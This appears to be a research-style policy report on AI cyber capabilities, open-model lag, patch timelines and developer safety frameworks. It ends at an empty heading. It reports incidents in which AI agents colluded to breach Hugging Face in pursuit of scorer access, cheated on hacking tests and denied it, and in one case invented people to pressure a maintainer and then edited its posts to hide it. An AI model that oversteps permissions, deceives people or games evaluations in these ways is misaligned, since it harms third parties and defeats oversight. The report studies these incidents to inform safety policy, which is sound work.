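The lag also depends on how reliable an attacker needs the model to be. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. Kimi K3 also gained full control of the target program in none of 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in an average of 20. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 has now had its first successes on CyScenarioBench, another test of long attacks, where closed models first succeeded in early 2026. An attacker who needs only an occasional success would therefore wait much less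 time than one who needs a dependable tool.

### How long did Mythos Preview's lead last?

Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and gave it to the first Glasswing partners on 7 April. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and, KrASIA reports, delayed its public release by about two weeks. GLM-5.3 therefore became publicly available about six months after Anthropic started using Mythos Preview, but less than five months after the first outside defenders got access to it.

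Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic concluded that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview scored similarly on a test of attacks against Chrome. According to Kumari, GLM-5.3 also took full control of the target program in 4% of tasks on an internal Anthropic benchmark where Claude Opus 4.6 had failed every time. Epoch's index is less clear evidence that GLM-5.3 had caught up. If the index's lag of six to seven months counts back from August, GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of around February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and would not yet have caught up.

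Open models may also catch up faster in some skills than in others. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own figures, which put GLM-5.3 slightly ahead of Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 at detecting flaws (84.5% to 83.8%) but well behind in a timed test of building attacks (130 tasks completed to 247). If independent tests confirm this pattern, it is fairly good news for defenders, because they can repair a flaw without building an attack. Z.ai's public ledger already lists 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects.

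### Comparing the lead with the time needed for repairs

Suppose a comparable model becomes generally available L months after the first one, and defenders need D months to fix the flaws that the first one reveals. If everyone gets the first model at once, attackers have D months in which some of those flaws are still open. If only defenders get it at first, then:

months of exposure = D − L, or zero if D is less than L

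| Months needed to fix the flaws (D) | Exposure with no restriction | Exposure if L is 4 | Exposure if L is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 12 | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| 48 | 48 | 44 | 41 |

Restriction works best when D is below L, because it removes the whole period of exposure. A longer lead would then add only a margin for error. When D is above L, restriction still saves L months, but they become a smaller part of the total as D grows. Speeding up repairs by a month is then worth as much as extending the lead by a month.

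The results of Project Glasswing support both very short and very long values of D. Serious open-source flaws took two weeks to patch on average, far below any estimate of L, but that average excludes flaws that were still unpatched. By 2 November, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported, or about 90 a month since April. At that rate, the other 4,458 would take about four years. This projection is crude because Anthropic's count may miss some patches and the pace could improve. Still, it suggests that restricted access gave much better protection against flaws that maintainers patched quickly than against the backlog as a whole.

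Finding flaws faster can add to the backlog of repairs. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes a spike in published vulnerabilities after Mythos appeared. More reports lengthen D unless there are more people or better tools to write and check the repairs.

Defenders also start at different times. The organisations that joined Glasswing in early June had just under three months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3. Those that first gained access through Anthropic's new tiers in October had no lead over GLM-5.3's users.

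A fix protects users only once they receive it, and publishing it before then can help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 used published Firefox fixes to build working attacks before users had received the update. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders' head start therefore did not protect users between a fix's publication and its delivery. Software makers can respond by shortening that gap.

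Slow updating has become more dangerous. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between discovering a flaw and confirming a working attack fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours.

### What partial fixing changes

The simple formula treats the flaws as either all open or all fixed. In practice, defenders fix some each month. If they repair half of the remaining flaws every h months, then:

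share still open after L months = 0.5^(L ÷ h)

With a half-life of two months, 25% of the flaws are still open after four months and 9% after seven. With a half-life of 12 months, 79% are open after four months and 67% after seven. A longer lead helps in both cases, even though the repairs are never quite complete.

Fixing most of a system's flaws may not protect it, since an attacker often needs only one. If a system has ten serious flaws and each has a 90% chance of being fixed in time, there is a 65% chance that at least one is still open. If each has a 99% chance of being fixed, that falls to 10%. The last few repairs can therefore matter more than the first few. Maintainers with a short lead gain more by finishing the most exposed systems first than by fixing a few flaws in every system.

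These calculations are pessimistic in one respect, because the attackers' model may not find all the same flaws. If 40 out of 100 flaws are still open and the attackers' model finds only 30% of those, attackers have 12 they can use. But their model may also find flaws that the first model missed, and the defenders' lead would not have helped them fix those.

In biology, the same lead would give defenders a smaller share of the time they need. If a vaccine would take a year and a dangerous model spreads in four months, they get only a third of that time, even if researchers know which pathogen to prepare for. The lag may also differ, since AISI warns that its hacking results are not evidence about other capabilities.

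### What unequal computing power changes

Having a comparable model does not give an attacker comparable resources. Developers with fewer chips also take longer to catch up, which lengthens L. Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reportedly told investors he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000. According to Transformer, he expected Huawei's shortage to last at least three years. If Moonshot really did use Nvidia's chips for Kimi K3, the shortage may not hold back every Chinese company equally.

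Using more computing power to run a model shortens the delay that secrecy and restricted access create, because it lets people get more out of a weaker model. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. An attacker willing to pay for extra attempts may therefore not have to wait for an open model that fully matches the closed one.

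Suppose an open model completes an attack in one attempt out of ten, as Kimi K3 did. If the attempts are independent, 20 attempts have an 88% chance of at least one success. AISI estimated that a long attempt with GLM-5.2 cost $46, so 20 attempts at that price would cost $920, which many criminals could afford. However, defenders of a real network might detect the early failures, whereas AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

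Wealthy defenders can use far more computing power than most attackers. This helps them find flaws and draft repairs, but it doesn't shorten D much when a volunteer has to check each repair. The extra computing power therefore helps a company like Microsoft more than it helps a small open-source project that Microsoft's customers also depend on.

Even if open models catch up completely, a developer has some reason to keep its systems secure, because security also protects its work from sabotage. Thiergart argues that rival states would then have more incentive to sabotage each other's models, especially once AI does much of the research. A developer that lost weeks or months to sabotage might never catch up with its rivals.

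### Measurements that would settle the dispute

The most useful missing figure is D. Software makers could report how long each serious flaw takes to go from discovery to a repair on most users' machines, including flaws that are still open. Separate figures for browsers, open-source libraries, hospitals and industrial equipment would help, since a single average would hide the slowest. The case for restricting access is strong if most dangerous flaws are repaired within four months. If most take years, a few more months of secrecy will achieve little without money for repairs.

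Testers should also measure how often different models find the same flaws. They could keep an old version of a piece of software, record what the first model finds in it, and give the same version to each new open model. If the open models find few of the same flaws, fixing the flaws the first model found gives defenders less protection against the open models.

To measure L, evaluators need unpublished tests that they run on every major model, with refusals removed and the same budget for each. They should report the cost of a reliable success as well as the date of the first one. Developers would have to say when a capability first appeared internally, because counting from the public launch leaves out the time when only the developer had it.

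Measuring how much distillation contributes would require cooperation from a company that uses it. The company could train two otherwise identical models, one with a stronger model's answers and one without, and compare them on the same tests. A large difference would show that restricting those answers could delay rivals considerably.

Independent inspectors could test developers' security against RAND's levels and publish the results without revealing particular weaknesses. Developers could report suspected thefts to the inspectors in confidence. This would replace guesses about whether developers meet SL2 or SL3 with evidence, though inspectors would still miss thefts that developers hadn't noticed.

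## Have AI models themselves acted as attackers?

Securing weights and vetting users delay human attackers, but neither helps if a model attacks someone while its own developer is running it. In most AI-assisted crime, a person chooses the victim and the model is a tool. A model counts as an attacker if it breaks into a real system without permission and without being told to. The case is stronger if the model continues after recognising that it has no permission. Several incidents in 2026 meet the basic standard, though all of the well-documented ones happened during testing or training.

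### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI ran the test on computers it had tried to isolate from the internet, and it switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests to see the most the models could do. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes what happened next.

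Two models took part. Most of the damage came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist at long tasks and never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already publicly available, had a smaller role. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents running these models. Each had its own task and was supposed to be unable to contact the others.

Some of the agents found a way to leave messages for each other on a shared internal service. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on that service. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

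The agents reached the internet through an unknown flaw in the shared service and found login credentials that Hugging Face's users had accidentally exposed. From 11 to 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of the company's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained more credentials and some internal data. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one server process to having administrative access to several groups of machines.

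The attack slowed before anyone stopped it. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July, and the investigators could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. It announced the break-in on 16 July but did not yet know who was responsible.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems led its staff to files containing Hugging Face credentials. They asked Hugging Face to cancel them and learned that it had already cancelled some while responding to its own break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI discovered that it was the source of the break-in. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of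 the research model and its derivatives, and it later introduced the monitoring and stop functions described earlier.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

The behaviour had begun more than two months before the attack, during ordinary training. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it could not open. The agent tried to break out to the internet but failed. Four days later, another agent left a note asking whether any other agent had a file it needed.

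| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Exchanged messages and, by 26 May, reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed some of this activity |
| 27 June | Probed the internal network during a hacking test | Staff investigated an alert and let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the shared service, which they had already taken over | Staff took it offline, fixed weaknesses and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
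| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack |
| 19–20 July | Took over more of OpenAI's research systems | Staff followed up an alert, stopped the tests and traced the link to Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on these missed warnings, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) describes the whole incident as a failure of monitoring and governance. That criticism is fair, because OpenAI's staff had found in early July that agents controlled an internal service, but those leading the incident response did not realize that the agents were also communicating. Staff fixed the software flaw, and the agents found another within days.

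Better incident response would probably have prevented the attack, but its absence doesn't explain why the agents attacked. CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI attributed the incident to a failure of alignment as much as of security.

### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly hoped to learn from Hugging Face's systems how the test's automated scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Early accounts said instead that the agents wanted to steal the test's answers, and OpenAI's technical report still describes the behaviour as looking for solutions online.

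The investigators had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned learning about the scorer or gaining access to it, and 89 mentioned finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or records was the main motive for about 30%, though the two often overlapped. OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent obtained the text, and the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

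Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent acknowledged that it had no permission and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One declined to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security).

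None of the agents tried to alert a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some agents thought reporting the problem was not their job or saw no way to do it, and others reported it to the message board instead. A developer therefore can't count on other copies of a model to alert a human, at least when the developer has not trained them to do so or given them an obvious channel.

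Only a small share of the agents that OpenAI launched took part, but many of the others may never have found the board. Among 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Even if any one agent is unlikely to start an attack, others are likely to follow once one does.

### How far to trust the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and read reasoning that companies normally keep private, so their findings are much better evidence than a company's statement alone. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they wrote that any removal important to their conclusions was disclosed.

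The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to search and summarise them. The same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators found errors in its work and thought it often took the attackers' point of view too readily. They did not notice it lying, but were not confident they would have caught it if it had.

OpenAI also limited the inquiry to the days around the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators did not study how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI's own account is still the main evidence on these questions.

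### Other incidents in testing and training

The Claude break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July affected three real organisations and dated back to April. They happened during "capture the flag" exercises, in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of data. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the instructions said there was no internet access and set no limits on where Claude could go. Claude therefore treated the real systems it came across as part of the exercise.

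This is weaker evidence of deliberate overstepping than the Hugging Face attack, because Anthropic had given the model false information about its surroundings. But the institute adds that Claude kept going after its reasoning had flagged a problem. The organisations whose systems it entered also suffered a real intrusion, regardless of what the model believed they were.

In September, an OpenAI model in training got around a restriction, reached the internet and sent a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the training run. The model broke a rule but didn't attack anyone, so the case is mainly evidence that the restrictions still had gaps.

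METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Less serious cheating is also common in tests. AISI reported in July that every model it had examined sometimes cheated in its hacking tests by taking a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they often did not admit cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

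### AISI's 122 runs

A week after publishing those rates, AISI had an incident of its own. It was comparing two simulated computer networks by having seven models try to break into them, in 122 runs. It gave the models live internet access to download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs.

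| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure a volunteer maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

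The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They had no system for watching the agents' actions in real time. AISI has since begun adding one, along with tighter limits on internet access and checks that each task is solvable.

Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. This gap may reflect a real difference between the models, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and reused, so a single bad run may have led to several others. The five other models never overstepped, but they had only 44 runs between them, too few to rule out a rate of several per cent.

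The agents' instructions were also incomplete. According to OpenAI's account of the test, the prompt identified the simulated networks and named several systems as off limits, but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI had assumed models with alignment training would not need to be told. AISI can't say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. An agent that believed the maintainer was part of a simulation would be less deceptive than it looks, but just as dangerous to the project.

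AISI later simulated outsiders as well, so that its tests did not endanger real ones. In September, The Next Web reported AISI's tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, again with OpenAI's hacking filters off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an attack on simulated software suppliers outside its assigned target without being asked to. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs.

### Attacks that people directed

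These cases differ from the spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Claude against about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Claude did most of the technical work, and the operators made only a handful of important decisions. But they chose the victims, deceived Claude about the purpose of the work and wanted the stolen information.

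The amount of work a model does is a poor test of whether it is the attacker. Claude may have been as autonomous from hour to hour in the spying campaign as OpenAI's agents were in July, but people directed the campaign, and Anthropic could ban them and governments could pursue them. Nobody at OpenAI wanted to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff were authorised and had a legitimate purpose, so vetting the users would not have prevented the attack.

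The two kinds of threat may also merge. OpenAI expects human attackers to copy the way its agents shared discoveries and divided up the work. A criminal who starts a group of agents like this might choose only the first victim and leave the agents to choose the others.

### Were the tests to blame?

One explanation is that evaluators caused the behaviour by giving capable models impossible tasks, vague limits and weak barriers. If so, the behaviour should largely disappear once they fix these faults.

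Evidence from ExploitGym supports this. Of its 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. In AISI's test, a faulty prompt led some agents to believe that no permitted solution existed.

But some of AISI's agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. ExploitGym's instructions also clearly limited agents to the specified flaw. Impossible tasks also arise outside tests. The agent that tried to escape in May was filling in a spreadsheet, and office workers will often ask an agent for a file it can't open. Correcting the tests would protect Hugging Face from the next one, but it wouldn't make the model safe to use.

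Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that commentators suspected developers of staging the incidents to advertise their models. This is hard to believe of the July attack, because Hugging Face detected and announced it before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. AISI also lacks this motive, because it has no model to sell.

### Were the models just pursuing their tasks?

On another reading, the models pursue whatever task they have and treat rules and other people's property as obstacles. Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

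If this reading is right, models will overstep more often when a task is hard and they have plenty of time, and any damage will be a by-product. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when their task was harder and they could do more reasoning. The agents' interest in the scorer also fits, since they were trying to get a passing score rather than Hugging Face's secrets for their own sake.

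Training appears to have strengthened this behaviour. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original and copied it, and training rewarded the result. During part of one training run for the research model, agents probed off-limits systems more and more often. The frequency of unauthorised communication stayed about the same during training, but serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply.

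Devotion to a task doesn't explain why some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. In the motive analysis, 21 of the 100 agents mentioned helping their peers or the group. OpenAI thinks this behavior came from training models to work in teams and carried over to agents that should have been working alone. The resulting tendency to help other agents is more worrying than simple cheating, because a company may be relying on one agent to report another.

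### Does the tendency grow with capability?

The most worrying possibility is that models become more inclined to overstep as they become more capable. If so, a newer model should overstep more often than an older one in the same test, even when the task is solvable and the limits are clear.

AISI's simulation seems to fit this, since Astra's rate was more than four times Sol's. But AISI counted completed attacks, so the rate depends on skill as well as willingness. If both models had tried in 30% of runs, and Sol had succeeded in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97%, AISI would have got almost exactly the same results. The number of attempts would be a better measure of the tendency to attack.

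In one of OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI's safety overview also reports that Astra is much less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office work. OpenAI's system card attributes this to improvements throughout training, from the choice of data to how OpenAI graded the model's work.

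Socket, a software security company, complains that the launch announcement left out the less favourable outside test results, although the system card described them. Both sets of results can be accurate. Astra may have learned to stay within limits in situations like those OpenAI trained and tested it on, but not in the one AISI built. It may also have behaved differently in OpenAI's test because it recognised that it was being tested. Either way, a score of 0% on one test is a poor basis for giving a model wide access.

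The evidence best supports the view that these models overstep their limits while pursuing a task, and that training can strengthen or weaken this tendency. Faulty tests gave them the opportunity. It is unclear whether more capable models overstep more often, but greater capability clearly makes the consequences worse. The agent that tried to reach the internet on 8 May failed, but others succeeded less than three weeks later.

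### The missing rate in ordinary use

Nobody has published a reliable figure for how often models attack outsiders in everyday work. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 8% of its runs, but it had given hard hacking tasks to models with open internet access and no hacking filters. AISI says there is no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

OpenAI reran its test with the software and instructions that its customers' agents use, and found that the tendency to break into outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold. The result is preliminary and comes from the company that sells the product. Even a large reduction may leave many incidents if people use agents heavily. For example, if an agent oversteps in 10% of difficult test runs, a hundredfold reduction lowers the rate to 0.1%, or 1,000 cases in a million equally difficult tasks. Most ordinary tasks are easier and have nothing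 to do with hacking, so the rate in everyday use could be far lower.

Known cases are also a biased sample, because they come mostly from organisations that looked for them and chose to publish. A company that monitors its agents badly will have fewer to report. OpenAI learned of its role in the July attack partly because the victim was another technology company with good records. A small business might not have noticed the attack, or might have blamed an ordinary criminal.

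METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers, to find out what motivated the models and how training produced those motives. A LessWrong forum user commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* goes further and wants investigators to have access like that of the American agency that investigates air crashes, required by law if companies refuse. Investigators with that access could have traced the July incident back into training, which OpenAI's terms did not allow. For anyone to calculate how often models attack, developers would also have to publish how many agent runs they monitored, what kinds of work the agents were doing and how many attacks the monitoring probably missed.

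## Will developers hold back when safeguards are not ready?

OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July 2026, two days after its agents had overloaded an internal service that they controlled. By 11 July, the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. A longer pause to find out what the agents had been doing would probably have prevented the attack. But a pause delays a company's products and lets rivals catch up, and that same company usually decides how long to wait.

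### The case for making development wait

"We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," wrote Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons. First, AI now does much of the work of building the next AI, so capabilities may improve faster than people learn to control them. Second, the attack on Hugging Face made him worry that within six to 12 months, agents as misaligned as those in the attack but more capable could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

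A delay helps only if developers have useful work to do during it. Amodei thinks that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models were too weak to deceive, cheat or hack in ways worth studying. He compares studying them to learning about human psychology from bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. He believes that an extra year or two of alignment research, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the danger.

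OpenAI similarly says that nobody should pursue AI that improves itself without human involvement "unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. OpenAI also tightened its requirements for training runs in August. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes its vice-president Amelia Glaese as saying that researchers would have to wait "as long as it takes" to meet them.

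Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

### The case against

Amodei also argues for moving quickly. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, even a short delay could lead to more deaths. But scientists can keep using existing models while a developer holds back a new one, so they would lose only the benefits the new model would have added.

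The harder objection concerns rivals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The effect of one company's delay depends on its lead:

time gained for everyone = the company's delay or its lead, whichever is shorter

If a developer is two months ahead of its nearest rival and waits six weeks, the world gets six more weeks before anyone has the new capability. If it waits six months and the rival does not, the world gains only two months, and a less careful company may then be ahead. The longer wait could still make the developer's own model safer, which matters if the main fear is that this model will escape or sabotage research.

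Estimates of the lead vary. Amodei says that the leading American companies are usually a few months apart at most, and that Chinese models usually trail them by no more than six to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up about 12% to 23% of a six-to-12-month lead. Measurements of open-weight models, many of them Chinese, put the gap at roughly three to seven months, in which case six weeks would be between a fifth and almost half of it. A developer can occasionally delay that long without losing its lead, but not many times in a row unless others wait too.

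Some people doubt that companies use the time well. Adler told Fortune in September that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. The blogger thezvi objects that Amodei promises to stop if Anthropic can no longer build AI safely but does not explain how the company would know. He also asks whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company took part. The answer would show how much of Amodei's opposition to a pause is due to concern about rivals and how much is due to the benefits of AI.

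### How a safety framework works

A safety framework should specify in advance when a company must wait, so that the company isn't deciding this when it already has a finished model and impatient customers. Most of the details below come from the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI adopted on 15 April 2025.

OpenAI tracks an ability if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must also be able to measure the ability, and the harm must be one that people could not have caused with the tools of 2021 and that is either immediate or impossible to remedy. The three kinds of ability that qualify are biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement.

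OpenAI sets two capability thresholds for each category of risk it tracks. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger considerably worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger, so OpenAI needs safeguards while it is still developing the model. In self-improvement, for example, a model reaches High if it helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. It reaches Critical if it outperforms human research scientists, or if it cuts the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

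Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests and treat the result as a lower bound on what people could get from the model. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, staff write a second report that lists the ways harm could occur, the safeguards against each, and the evidence that the safeguards work.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels" and links them to RAND's security levels. Anthropic also used to rely on fixed thresholds but now relies more on published goals and risk assessments.

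| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.2, effective 29 April 2026 | 2, April 2025; rewrite announced in August 2026 | 3, September 2025 |
| Main thresholds | Help with chemical or biological weapons; much faster AI research | High and Critical, in three kinds of ability | Critical levels for weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI research |
| Security required | At least its current protections, with dated goals for improvement | Stated controls for High; standard for Critical still to be set | Recommended RAND levels, which rise with the danger |
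| Internal models | Risk Reports discuss them | Covers agents that substantially advance the frontier | Safety case for large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI-research skills |
| Who decides | Company leaders; a trust can request outside review | Company leaders, on internal advice and with board oversight | Internal councils |
| If a safeguard is missing | Delay while it has a significant lead; otherwise it may continue | No release at High; halt development at Critical until it sets a standard | No release until a council accepts the safety case |

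OpenAI's rule for Critical models is the strictest in the table, but the halt lasts only until OpenAI itself has specified adequate safeguards. The company could therefore end the halt by publishing a standard, and no outsider has to agree that the standard is good enough.

Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may also lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must confirm that the situation has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and still protect its model better than the rival does. Announcing the change is a useful check, but doing better than the most careless competitor is a weak requirement.

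The 2025 forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it generally does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works. The post credits OpenAI with taking misalignment during internal use seriously. But of the three High thresholds, only the one for cyber requires safeguards against a misaligned model inside the company. A model that is very good at AI research would trigger only security controls, although it would be the best placed to sabotage that research.

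Companies also write separate documents for regulators. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit new laws. It said the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation for its practices, including those that go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI can therefore change those extra promises most easily.

### Anthropic's lost promise to pause

Anthropic introduced the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. Semafor describes the earlier policy as a binary trigger, under which Anthropic would stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless the company could be certain the model was safe.

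Anthropic had already loosened other parts of the policy. In 2023 it promised to define each safety level by the time it reached the one below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections without having fully defined the fourth level. Anthropic replied that it had changed this commitment in October 2024 and that its policy did include capability thresholds for the fourth level. However, it had not defined the "warning sign" tests that were also part of the original promise. Also in May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its third-level security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders.

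The thresholds were also getting harder to apply. In a version history entry for 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research. But it said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. A rule that stops training at a threshold is hard to follow if developers cannot tell whether a model has reached it.

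Two weeks later, on 24 February, version 3.0 replaced the trigger. Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with detailed goals, and Risk Reports that estimate the danger from its models. It would still delay development if it had a significant lead over competitors and could not show that it had contained a catastrophic risk. It no longer promises to wait if it lacks such a lead. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company can still pause whenever it sees fit. Later that month, version 3.2 gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

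PC Gamer reports that Anthropic defended the change by arguing that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The formula above shows why this is a good argument against a long pause by one company. It is weaker against short delays, because a company with even a modest lead can delay briefly without falling behind. It also becomes circular if every developer accepts it, because each waits for the others to hold back first. Anthropic's conduct nine months later suggests that one company could do more alone than the February argument implied.

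Critics also point to the timing of later decisions. The Next Web notes that Anthropic weakened its pledge in order to keep up with competitors, withheld its most powerful model on safety grounds, and then released a version of it four days before filing to go public. The sequence shows how strong the commercial pressure was, but it does not prove that Anthropic put money first, because Anthropic had added safeguards to the released version.

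The replacement is easier to judge by its record. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists goals that the company has completed, changed or retired. Anthropic planned to build an automated system for attacking its own biological-weapons filters by January 2027, and finished in October 2026. The system matched or beat the best human attacker on all eight test questions against each of three generations of filters.

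Other goals went less well. Anthropic postponed one stage of a security project, a trial of research on isolated networks, from 15 May to 30 September. It then declared the goal broadly achieved, although it had built the computing prototypes without focusing on the physical security to go with them. It also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data for conflicts with Claude's guidelines, saying the checks had found nothing its existing reviews missed. These explanations are reasonable, and outsiders can examine them only because Anthropic publishes them. But because Anthropic can postpone or drop its goals, they do not bind it as the old trigger would have.

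### What independent raters found

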